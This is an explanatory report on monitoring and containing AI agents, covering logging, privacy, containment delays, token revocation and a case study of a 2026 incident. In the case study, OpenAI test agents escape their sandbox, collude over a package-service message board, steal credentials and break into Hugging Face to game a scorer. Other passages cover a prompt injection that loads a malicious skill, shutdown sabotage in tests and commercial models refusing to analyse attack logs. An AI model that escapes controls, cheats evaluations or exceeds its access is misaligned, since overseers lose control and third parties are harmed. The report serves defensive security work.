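The prompt records could look normal because they contain only what passes between the user, the agent program and the model. They show the model calling a tool, the server returning a correct answer and the work continuing. But the server is a separate program with the user's permissions. It can read a file of credentials and send them elsewhere without including this in its answer, so the theft doesn't appear in the prompt records. On the device, after the same tool call, the server may read a file it doesn't need and connect to an unfamiliar address. CrowdStrike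 said its sensor detected the credentials leaving.

CrowdStrike controlled this demonstration and chose an attack that suited its product. The demonstration doesn't show how often the sensor would catch such a theft on an ordinary laptop, or how many harmless plug-ins it would flag. But the underlying point doesn't depend on the product, because any local program can do things it doesn't report.

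A demonstration could just as easily favour prompt records. If an agent misread a request and used a remote email tool to send a customer list to the wrong company, the laptop would record an encrypted connection to the usual email service, while the agent's record could contain the recipient's address and the misread request.

### Reading logs later and raising alerts during the task

*Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, distinguishes activity logs from real-time monitoring. Logs let someone work out afterwards what happened and who was responsible, while monitoring analyses activity as it occurs and can flag a problem during the task. Either can be used without the other. In the paper's analogy, a messaging service can delete harmful messages automatically without keeping chat histories.

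Monitoring works best for rules that a program can check immediately, such as a ban on a certain tool, a spending limit or a block on sending out sensitive data. Some harms aren't visible in any single action. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens, interviews and hires job candidates over a long period. Bias might appear only after hundreds of decisions, so the company would need to keep logs for months or years to detect it.

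Logs can also show how far a known problem has spread. In the other attack that CrowdStrike demonstrated, instructions in a GitHub discussion directed an agent to load a malicious skill. A search of the logs found 12 agents that had used the same skill.

In 2024 these were proposals, although some model providers already monitored for abuse and common agent frameworks already logged certain actions. Security companies have since turned them into products. CrowdStrike made its first AI monitoring product generally available in December 2025 and added protection on endpoints in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026). Falcon Guardian followed in September. SentinelOne announced real-time monitoring of agents and MCP servers in March, according to Security Boulevard's *SentinelOne Announces AI Agent Security, Red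 Teaming, and Auto Investigation GA* (2026). In October it announced its product that links prompts to actions.

In their 2024 proposal, Chan and colleagues mainly expected the companies that run agents and those that provide tools to do the monitoring. With these products, an employer can do it too, with a security company's help. The employer gets a fuller view of its own agents but can't see anyone else's. Its records are therefore unlikely to reveal, for example, several companies' agents colluding to raise prices, which Chan and colleagues also wanted monitoring to detect.

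Monitoring described as "real time" can also lag behind an agent's actions. Claude Code exports its events every five seconds by default, so an event waits two and a half seconds on average before it leaves the laptop. An alert based on the export could arrive while an hour-long task is still running, but an agent can send out a small file of credentials in well under a second. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues more generally that conventional monitoring may not work for agents because of their speed and scale. To prevent the harm, a check has to run between the model's request and the action.

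### What detailed logs expose

The records that best explain an agent's behaviour also contain the most private information. The logs of an agent that answers complaints may include customers' medical or financial details, and an employee's request for help with a letter may reveal her own illness. Anthropic lets organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans export prompts, responses and tool use from Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Enterprise customers can also retrieve transcripts of whole sessions.

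Leaving out the prompt text only partly protects employees' privacy. According to Last9, the fields that Claude Code exports include the user's email address and the length of the prompt. A few weeks of these events would show when each employee works and how much they rely on the agent.

Chan and colleagues warn that as agents do more of people's work, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. Agents may be easier to watch than people, because so much of their activity passes through one company. Governments or the companies that run agents could use this visibility for unjustified surveillance. So could an employer that collects every prompt, or a security company that stores the prompts of thousands of employers. A central store of prompts and tool results would also be very attractive to thieves, since some results will contain passwords and keys.

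The paper suggests limiting how many records each person can see, and in how much detail. Most readers might get only totals, or records without names. An investigator could request one user's identifiable records by showing a compelling need, perhaps to an outside adjudicator. A company could also monitor in real time and store nothing, but it would have little to examine if it discovered a theft a month later.

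A sensible compromise would be to keep trace IDs, tool names and times for a long period, since they link an agent to its actions. Prompts and tool results contain the private content, so they would be deleted much sooner unless an investigation needed them. As a result, some late investigations could establish what an agent did but not why.

### Silent discovery and a notice to staff

Companies also have to decide what to tell employees. Canale and Soulis quote Microsoft's deployment guidance for finding local agents, which states that "end users are not notified or affected". They object that this gives the company a list of agents but doesn't give employees the information they need to follow the policy.

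The Agent Detector never reads prompts, conversations or file contents. It removes recognisable keys and passwords from the command lines it records, and when it finds a custom address for a model service, it keeps only the hostname. If it finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window that lists the tools it detected and links to the company's AI policy. The user has to tick a box to close the window, which reappears at every scan while the agent remains.

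Agent Detector records which version of the notice the user accepted. Canale and Soulis point out that this record doesn't prove the user read the notice or was even present. Any program running under the user's account, presumably including the agent the notice was about, could write the same entry.

Agent Detector is more like Microsoft's product than it first appears. It also has a silent mode, which Canale and Soulis recommend for a trial period so that a company can find false alarms before interrupting anyone. An employer using Microsoft's product can tell its staff by other means, and in France it would have to, because employers may not collect personal information about employees through a device without telling them about it first. A pop-up after the first scan would come too late. French employers with at least 50 staff must also consult the works council before introducing tools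 that can monitor employees. Canale and Soulis add that ticking the box shouldn't count as consent under the EU's data protection law, since employees are rarely free to refuse.

Agent Detector collects no content, but it can still harm privacy because its hourly findings build up into a timeline of when each person uses an agent. Canale and Soulis therefore treat how long the findings are stored and who may search them as part of the design. The approach also can't replace activity logs, because it can show that Claude Code was active at two o'clock but not that it closed ticket 4172.

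Nobody has yet measured whether the notice changes what employees do, and Canale and Soulis leave that question to future field studies. Employees could easily come to dismiss an hourly window with a checkbox without reading it, as they do with an agent's permission requests.

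## Why detection prevents harm only when someone can stop the agent

A notice may persuade an employee to close an unapproved agent, but it can't stop an agent that is already causing harm. That takes containment, which means ending the agent's processes, cutting its connections or removing its access.

### Three delays

Harm continues while the company detects the problem, decides what to do and waits for its action to take effect. If the agent exposes records at a steady rate, the total is:

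records exposed = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time for the action to work)

Suppose an agent is copying 100 customer records a minute to an outside address. A monitoring tool raises an alert after 5 minutes. The security team takes 30 minutes to decide to stop the agent, and the action takes another 60 minutes to work, perhaps because the agent's token remains valid for that long.

| Case | Detect | Decide | Take effect | Records exposed |
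|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original delays | 5 min | 30 min | 60 min | 9,500 |
| Instant detection | 0 min | 30 min | 60 min | 9,000 |
| Faster decision and action | 5 min | 1 min | 1 min | 700 |

Perfect detection would save only 500 of the 9,500 records, while cutting the two later delays to a minute each would save 8,800.

These results hold only if detection is fast. If nobody noticed the agent for a week, it would copy about a million records in that time, and the 90 minutes after detection would add less than 1%. An unregistered agent on an unmonitored machine could easily go unnoticed that long, so for such agents, faster detection would prevent more harm than a faster response.

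The amount of data matters too. If the company had only 5,000 customers, the agent would finish copying in 50 minutes. Instant detection would not reduce the loss, because the team would still take 90 minutes to respond. The faster response would limit the loss to 700 customers' records.

Some harm, such as a deleted table or a leaked password, happens too quickly for any response to prevent it. Criminal intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they compromise, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to CrowdStrike figures cited in TechInformed by Frank Balonis, security chief at the software company Kiteworks. A seven-minute response would be fast enough to stop the average intruder from spreading, but only a limit already in place could stop the fastest one.

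### What each response leaves running

Security teams have several ways to contain an agent, and most of them stop only part of it.

| Response | What it stops | What it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| End the session | The agent program and its loop | Sub-agents elsewhere, scheduled jobs, commands already running, and every credential |
| Revoke credentials | New access with those credentials | The agent itself, its other credentials, and tokens that services accept until they expire |
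| Isolate the device | Most traffic to and from the laptop | Local processes, which can still delete files; agents in the cloud; copies of credentials elsewhere |
| Block a network address | Traffic to that address from the devices the block covers | Other routes to the same service, and agents with local models |
| Disable the agent in its platform | New runs on that platform | Copies elsewhere, tokens already issued, and any service account it used |
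| Restore data | Nothing | The agent, its access, and any copies it has sent out |

Ending the session is usually the quickest response, but it may not stop everything the agent has started. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* points out that an agent may already have delegated tasks to other agents, handed out API keys and started work in parallel. Ending the original agent's session doesn't cancel that work or revoke the keys.

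The exposure formula then applies to each part separately. Suppose the agent on the laptop copies 60 records a minute and a sub-agent in a provider's cloud copies another 40. The team stops the first after 7 minutes but the second only after 95. The total is 60 × 7 + 40 × 95, or 4,220 records, about six times the 700 the team would expect if it thought it had stopped both after 7 minutes.

Scheduled jobs can restart the harm after it seems to be over. If the agent has set up a nightly script on a company server, the script will still run after the agent's session ends. The team needs to search for jobs, scripts and accounts that the agent created, and the activity records are a good place to start. It helps to save a list of the agent's running processes before ending them, because it may be harder to tell afterwards which ones belonged to the agent.

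Blocking the model provider's address stalls an agent's loop because the agent can no longer get its next step from the model, but a shell command it has already started will continue. The block also interrupts every approved agent that uses the same provider on the affected devices. Blocking a single tool may not stop an agent. When Sophos' software blocked one Windows utility, Codex tried another.

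An agent might also interfere with attempts to stop it. The Stanford article criticises guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, for recommending emergency shutdowns while citing tests in which models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms 79 times out of 100. The article doesn't describe those tests, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often an office agent would do this. But a coding agent that runs under a developer's account can close the monitoring program or edit its settings if the developer can, so a reliable stop has to work from outside that account.

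### Revoking a token

Revocation means making a credential or grant stop working before it expires. OAuth complicates this because an application often holds two kinds of token. It presents an access token to the service that holds the data. When that token expires, the application uses a longer-lasting refresh token to get a new one. If the security team revokes only the access token, the agent can use the refresh token to get another.

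*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way for an application to tell the issuing server to cancel a token. The last draft before the standard, edited by Lodderstedt, requires the server to invalidate the token immediately but notes that the change may reach some servers later than others. If the application cancels a refresh token, the issuing server should also cancel the related access tokens, when it supports cancelling them.

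Revoking an agent's grant may not end its access immediately. Some services check with the issuing server that each token is still valid. Others check only the signature and expiry time in the token itself, which is faster, but they accept a revoked token until it expires. If access tokens last an hour and the team revokes the grant at a random moment, the current token has 30 minutes left on average. An agent reading 100 records a minute would read another 3,000 in that time, after the console had reported that the revocation succeeded.

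The 2013 standard also works poorly in an emergency because the application that holds the token sends the revocation request, and a misbehaving agent is unlikely to do so. Administrators normally use each service's own console instead, one at a time. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes letting an incident-response tool or identity provider ask a server to cancel all of a user's tokens and make the user sign in again. That would stop an agent that works through the user's grants, but it would also disconnect her calendar, her phone's mail and everything else connected the same way. It would not affect a copied API key. The proposal was still a draft in February 2026.

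Continuous access evaluation addresses the remaining problem that services keep accepting a session after something has changed. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages that one system can send another about human or "robotic" users, devices, sessions and applications. For example, when an administrator ends an agent's session at the identity provider, the provider sends a "session revoked" message to each connected service. The service can then cut the agent's access immediately instead of waiting for its token to expire.

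The OpenID Foundation (2025), an industry standards body, approved the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) as final in September 2025. It helps a company only to the extent that the services the company uses have adopted it. The foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers three kinds of message, about revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer meet company rules, but a product can comply without supporting all three. Microsoft has its own version of continuous access evaluation, which CyberDefenders' *Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP)* distinguishes from the open standard. A buyer should therefore ask which messages a product acts on, and how quickly.

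Many agents never have their access revoked. In a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, 30% of agent pilot projects had stalled or ended. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that most of these projects had real credentials that nobody removed.

### What companies say they can do

*The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026), a post from the market research firm IDC, reports that 60% of security leaders lack basic containment controls for agents and that 35% cannot shut down a rogue agent after deployment. IDC's content marketing director wrote the post, which ends by promoting an IDC research service. It doesn't give the number of respondents, the sponsor or the wording of the questions, so readers can't tell what counted as a basic control. The 35% is also hard to interpret because a company with no off switch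 for an agent may still be able to stop it by deleting its account.

Kiteworks found a similar pattern. According to Balonis, 56% to 59% of organisations had adopted each of several governance measures, including monitoring and human review, but 37% to 40% had adopted containment measures such as kill switches. Six in ten couldn't quickly stop a misbehaving agent. This is compatible with IDC's 35%, since stopping an agent quickly is harder than stopping it eventually. Balonis doesn't give the sample either, and he recommends controls at the point of data access, which Kiteworks sells.

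The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that 58% of respondents "indicate detection and response take five hours or longer". This survey is separate from the Alliance's survey about unknown agents. According to the Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 445 IT and security professionals answered it online in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

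The Alliance doesn't state whether the 58% refers to all respondents or only to the 47% who had experienced an incident. If everyone answered, at least 11% of respondents must have reported a time of five hours or more without having had an incident. The question also combines detection with response, so it doesn't show which was slow. A team that took five hours to notice an agent and one minute to stop it would give the same answer as a team that noticed immediately and took five hours to stop it, although they need different remedies.

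EMA surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for the security company Cequence. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 32.2% could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. The respondents don't represent companies in general, because TechInformed reports that 71% worked for organisations headquartered in North America and about half for organisations with 1,000 to 2,499 employees.

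Columbus reports VentureBeat's July 2026 finding that only 18% of 116 enterprises isolated their highest-risk agents and only 8% combined isolation with enforcement. Isolation here presumably means running an agent in a separate environment from the start, unlike isolating a laptop, which is an emergency response. Running agents this way would limit harm even if nobody was watching. VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* put the share that isolated their highest-risk agents at three in ten in June, based on 107 enterprises. Companies are unlikely to have dismantled that much isolation in a month, so the difference more likely reflects a change in who answered. With samples this small, neither figure is precise.

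All of these surveys rely on respondents' own estimates, and none timed an actual response. In all of them, many security teams don't expect to stop an agent within minutes. People who work in security have little reason to exaggerate their own weakness, but most of the surveys' sponsors sell products meant to fix it.

### Map the agents or limit them first

Andrew Obadiaru, the security chief at Cobalt, told VentureBeat that the first step is "to know what you have". He would identify the agents and map their effective permissions before buying any tool. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the usual argument for this order, that a company can't enforce policies on agents or respond to incidents involving them if it doesn't know they exist.

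CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, said at CrowdStrike's conference that limits belong "at the infrastructure layer, not in the agent's reasoning". Other text the agent reads may override an instruction not to read payroll data, but a database can block the request regardless of what the model decides. Moses also said that containers, which separate programs running on one machine, are not an adequate security boundary for an agent. Some companies that claim to isolate their agents might therefore not be isolating them adequately.

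Both men have professional reasons for their emphasis. Obadiaru is a former auditor, and Moses's employer, Amazon, sells infrastructure and was CrowdStrike's first design partner for Falcon Guardian. Obadiaru was talking about what to do first and Moses about where to put the controls, so a company could follow both men's advice.

The order still matters when money and staff are short, but the Alliance's argument about it goes too far, because a company can enforce a policy on an agent it has never heard of. If the customer database limits each account to 10 records a minute, the agent in the earlier example exposes 950 records instead of 9,500, even with the same three delays and no better detection. The limit applies to a registered agent, a home-made script and a thief with a stolen password. A rule that stops the database from sending anything to outside addresses could prevent that theft.

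The Stanford article makes a related case for checking actions in advance. It objects to requiring human review after a certain number of tool calls, because by then the agent may already have made the decisions that matter. This is a good objection to late checkpoints, but the article also argues that agents don't work in separate steps where a checkpoint could fit. A check can fit after the model requests a tool call and before the agent program executes it. It has to be selective enough that people still read what they approve.

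Limits have weaknesses that only better information can fix. The database limit must allow legitimate work, and the account that makes nightly backups may need a million records an hour. An unlisted agent using that account would get the same exception. Obadiaru is therefore right that someone has to list the accounts that need unusual access, though that list is much shorter than a list of all agents. No limit on a company database will help with data that an employee has already uploaded to an outside agent.

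Moses's rule that an agent's scope should never exceed its human operator's has a similar weakness. It prevents an agent from giving a junior employee an administrator's access, but does little when the operator is an administrator.

Visibility is also useful for reasons that don't depend on stopping the agent in time. In the earlier example, the team needs to know which 700 customers to warn after it has contained the agent. If the agent changed records instead of copying them, the team needs to know which changes to reverse. Auditors need evidence that the limits worked, but 46% of the leaders in the EMA survey couldn't easily produce a complete record of what an agent had done in the previous 30 days. Employees may also take more care if they know someone will notice an unapproved agent.

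Enforcement can itself improve visibility. When a service refuses a request, the refusal appears in its log, and a run of refusals from one account is a good reason to find out what is using that account. CrowdStrike has also tried the reverse, using detection to make enforcement easier. In a keynote demonstration that Columbus describes, Guardian found an engineer's Claude agent and registered it with CrowdStrike's identity service without human involvement. This could make the agent much easier to stop, because the company could disable its identity. But it also gives the agent a credential before anyone has decided whether the company wants the agent.

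It makes sense for most companies to limit agents' access to their most sensitive data while they are still mapping that access. Waiting for a complete inventory would leave that data exposed for months, and in the growth model the number of agents may rise faster than anyone can list them.

### The cost of stopping the wrong agent

A company could minimise exposure by stopping every agent at the first sign of trouble, but most of the agents it stopped would probably be doing useful work. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports that Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, classified 77.4% of AI agent sessions as legitimate. The figure relies on Arkose's own classification of agents visiting businesses' websites, so the proportion inside a company could be quite different. It is probably higher among agents that employees use for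 their own work.

Agents that go beyond their instructions are not necessarily dangerous either. In the Alliance's survey for Zenity, 53% of organisations reported that agents exceeded their intended permissions occasionally or sometimes. The Alliance's example is a procurement agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one to ask for a quote. The company would want to correct this but would have little reason to isolate a laptop over it.

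Whether an immediate stop is worth the disruption depends on how often the alerts are correct. Suppose one alert in ten is correct, and a person takes 30 minutes to decide whether to stop the agent. A harmful agent that steals 100 records a minute would take 3,000 records in that time, an average of 300 per alert. An automatic stop would prevent that loss but would also interrupt nine harmless agents for each harmful one. The company should accept those interruptions if each one only requires a developer to confirm what her agent is doing. But if each one halts all customer payments on the last day of the month, nine interruptions could do more harm than the theft.

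A sudden stop can also cause damage. An agent that is moving files may have deleted the originals before finishing the copies, and one that is updating a database may leave half the records in the new format. Pausing an agent between tool calls is therefore safer than stopping it during one, unless the call in progress is the harmful one. Revoking a shared service account also stops every other program that uses it.

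### Authority to act

In the example, much of the 30 minutes taken to decide might be spent finding someone who is allowed to make the decision. The Alliance says unclear ownership slows incident response because investigators can't tell whether an agent is malfunctioning or doing exactly what someone configured it to do. In its survey, only 15% of organisations reported that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

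A lack of evidence can also keep a company from stopping an agent. In Arkose's February 2026 survey of 300 enterprise leaders, which Stojan also reports, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. A company that demands proof before acting would often act too late. It could reasonably require much less evidence to pause an agent for ten minutes than to delete it.

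*The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), from INFORMS, a professional association for operations research and analytics, argues that executives should decide which kinds of action agents may take without supervision and which always need a person. Managers can assign emergency powers in advance in the same way. For example, the analyst on duty at night might be allowed to pause any agent for an hour without asking its owner, while only the owner or a senior manager could retire it. IDC recommends writing down who is responsible, who is accountable and whom to consult or inform. This will speed up the response only if the person named is available and has access to the right console.

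A company that can't stop its own agent is unlikely to get help from an outside authority. IDC describes a bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down certain AI systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill is aimed at catastrophic risks, which it doesn't define, so it wouldn't help a company whose invoice agent was paying the wrong supplier.

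### Rehearsals

INFORMS warns of documented kill switches that nobody has tested under realistic conditions. It recommends drills in which an agent misbehaves, and says companies should measure how long it takes to stop the agent as well as whether the stop works.

A useful drill would time the three delays separately. The security team could run a harmless test agent that copies made-up records, and give it a sub-agent, a scheduled job and its own token. One person would start it at an unannounced time, preferably at night or on a weekend, and the rest of the team would have to find and stop it. Timing should continue until the copying stops, because a console may show a token as revoked well before the token stops working. The team should check again the next day in case the scheduled job has started.

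Such a drill would give the company that ran it better evidence than any of the surveys. It might show that analysts noticed the agent in two minutes, spent 40 minutes looking for its owner and then revoked the wrong credential, in which case a faster detector would help very little.

Drills should also include a false alarm. If the team stops a legitimate agent and then needs a day to restart it, analysts will quickly learn to hesitate. Making agents easy to restart therefore helps analysts decide faster.

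### Which responses can be automatic

INFORMS suggests sorting agents' actions by their consequences and by how easily someone can reverse them. The same test works for responses to those actions. Software can safely respond alone when the response affects one agent and is easy to undo, but a person should usually decide on any response that affects many people or destroys something.

| Response | If the alert was wrong | Sensible default |
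|---|---|---|
| Hold one tool call for approval | The user waits briefly | Automatic |
| Pause one agent between calls | One task stops until someone resumes it | Automatic |
| Revoke one agent's token | The user has to connect it again | Automatic after a reliable alert |
| Isolate a laptop | The employee loses most network access | Automatic only with strong evidence of theft |
| Disable a shared service account | Every program that uses it may fail | A person decides |
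| Restore data from a backup | Legitimate changes may disappear | A person decides |

These defaults should change with the data at risk. If a shared account starts to export the entire payroll, a company might disable even that account automatically, provided the programs using it can tolerate an hour's interruption. A hospital might want a person to approve almost any stop affecting its medication system.

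Automation can cut the decision to a second or so, but it doesn't remove the third delay, the wait before the action takes effect. If a revoked token stays valid for another hour, an agent exposing 100 records a minute will still expose 6,000. It is better to start with the action that takes effect soonest, such as pausing the agent or having the database refuse its requests, and then revoke its credentials so that it can't regain access.

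Restoring data needs the most judgement. In their 2025 paper on infrastructure for agents, Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, which would void or undo an agent's actions. They note that rollbacks help with malfunctioning agents even if few other organisations adopt them, whereas agent IDs are useful only if others recognise them. They separate the question of when to undo a decision from the ability to undo it. For example, if an agent changed 200 salaries, 180 of them correctly, restoring last night's backup would reverse all 200 changes, along with any that people had made since. A rollback also cannot recover records an agent has already sent outside the company.

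## Who saw what, and when, in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI knew the agents existed because it had launched them. Both companies later published timelines that show much about what each company noticed, when it noticed, and how long it took to respond.

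The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. The agents could install software through a shared internal package service. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it gives customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

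### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI reports that the trouble began on May 12, during training, when an agent that lacked a file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board. By May 26, agents were also using it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time, but OpenAI doesn't describe any response.

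On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The staff on call then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

By then the agents had gained administrator access to the package service. They kept it until their heavy use made the service fail late on July 4. While investigating the outage, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of the takeover. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw the agents had used. It restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7.

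OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). But the incident response leaders had not yet understood how important the message board was. The model that later did most of the damage had also been trained while the board was available. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again by another route, and within about 16 hours they had a new message board.

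Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The June alert was one it failed to act on. The tool worked and the responders understood what it showed, so better detection would have added little.

Stopping the evaluation on June 27 might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents that entered Hugging Face came from later runs. OpenAI would also have had to keep the test paused until it knew why its agents were cooperating and had closed their routes out.

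### What Hugging Face recovered

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on July 27. Extracts posted by the blogger skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describe about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the daily totals:

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
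|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a base outside |
| Friday, July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday, July 11 | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading through its systems |
| Sunday, July 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| Monday, July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data and cleaning up |

The agents took 28% of their known actions in the first two days, before they entered Hugging Face's internal systems. The company knows about these early actions because it retrieved some of the agents' logs from their outside base while fighting the intrusion, then matched them with its own. Its security team could not have watched all 17,600 actions as they happened, and the agents may have taken others whose records it never recovered.

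According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to security challenges, stored in five datasets.

OpenAI and Hugging Face give slightly different accounts of what happened to the source code. OpenAI says an agent modified a private repository and proposed a change, but the branch was deleted before anyone merged it. Hugging Face's review, as noze summarises it, found no unauthorised commits or branches. This may mean only that none remained.

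### When Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system in which a language model sorts security records and looks for connections between them. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several security tools had produced signals, but the signals' priority did not rise as it should have, and they did not form a single picture while the attack was under way. Both accounts could be accurate if the system connected the signals late.

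It is uncertain how late the first alert came. The disclosure, published on Thursday, July 16, gives no time for the alert and dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, July 13, or possibly Sunday. But the Wall Street Journal reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. That would put the first alert on Saturday, July 11.

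The time of containment is clearer. The last recovered action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut the agents' network access. OpenAI dates the first exposure of Hugging Face's internal data to 04:38 UTC on Saturday, so the intrusion lasted about 58 hours.

If the first alert came on Saturday, Hugging Face detected the agents within a day but took about two more days to stop them. If it came on Monday, detection took almost two days, and about 94% of the recovered actions had already happened by then. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have slowed its response.

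To remove the agents, Hugging Face closed the route they had used to enter, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution.

Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyse the logs and reconstruct the attack, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the logs were full of attack commands. noze names those models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

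The agents had also disguised much of their traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after decoding the traffic. A company that stopped at the first search would not have known to revoke the rest.

### Three partial views

The agents' outside base was a container hosted by the cloud computing company Modal. It belonged to a Modal customer whose application accepted requests from the internet without a login. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that a customer's assets had been hacked, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

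| Organisation | Evidence it held | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents' reasoning, commands and messages, and activity on its own network | That its agents were inside Hugging Face |
| Modal and its customer | Presumably activity in the container and its network traffic | Presumably who was behind the activity, or that Hugging Face was the target |
| Hugging Face | Activity on its own systems, and later the logs from the container | Which company or model was behind the attack |

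Unlike the others, OpenAI already had the evidence it needed on its own systems. By 05:04 UTC on July 11, the agents had posted working Hugging Face credentials to their message board. Anyone reading the board that morning could have warned Hugging Face about 11 hours before the agents first ran their own commands on its servers.

The two companies also date the takeover of the container differently. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows the agents running commands with full control from 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI puts the first command at 08:30 and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. Hugging Face's time is probably more accurate, because it had logs from the container itself. OpenAI's own timeline also shows agents sharing instructions for the takeover at 03:32.

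### How OpenAI made the connection

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. Reuters, as quoted by Security Affairs, reported that the companies did not discuss the breach until about July 20, though its sources may not have counted a customer's enquiry. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in Reuters' reporting but did not respond when asked to describe them, according to extracts posted by skybrian.

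OpenAI's own investigation began with a separate alert about its package service. Its timeline for July 19, in UTC, shows how much happened before anyone stopped the agents:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool flags unusual activity linked to the package service |
| 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors |
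| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a server that hosts the package service |
| 17:34 | An agent completes the challenge that the test had set it |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The response began after five hours and 34 minutes. Some of these agents used a different model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. They regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the package service, so ending the earlier runs had not removed the danger.

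Over the next day, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had been using. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same storage account in its investigation. These shared identifiers connected the records the two companies had been studying separately. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first found the address, so it is unclear whether a fuller conversation on July 17 could have revealed the connection sooner.

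OpenAI announced its role on July 21. By July 23, staff had reported that everything using the family of experimental models was shut down. On July 29, OpenAI found another version from the same family handling a little traffic, and shut it down too.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

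Hugging Face's timeline describes the intruder as "an autonomous AI agent". That description is reasonable given what Hugging Face saw, which was a campaign run largely from one outside base. The METR and Redwood researchers, however, could read the separate transcripts. A defender relying on Hugging Face's logs might therefore have counted one intruder instead of 700.

The investigation found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons the researchers could not determine. The fall in activity that day is therefore weak evidence that Hugging Face's defences were working.

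Accounts of the agents' motive also differ. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating, but found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If so, securing the solutions would not by itself have removed their reason to break in.

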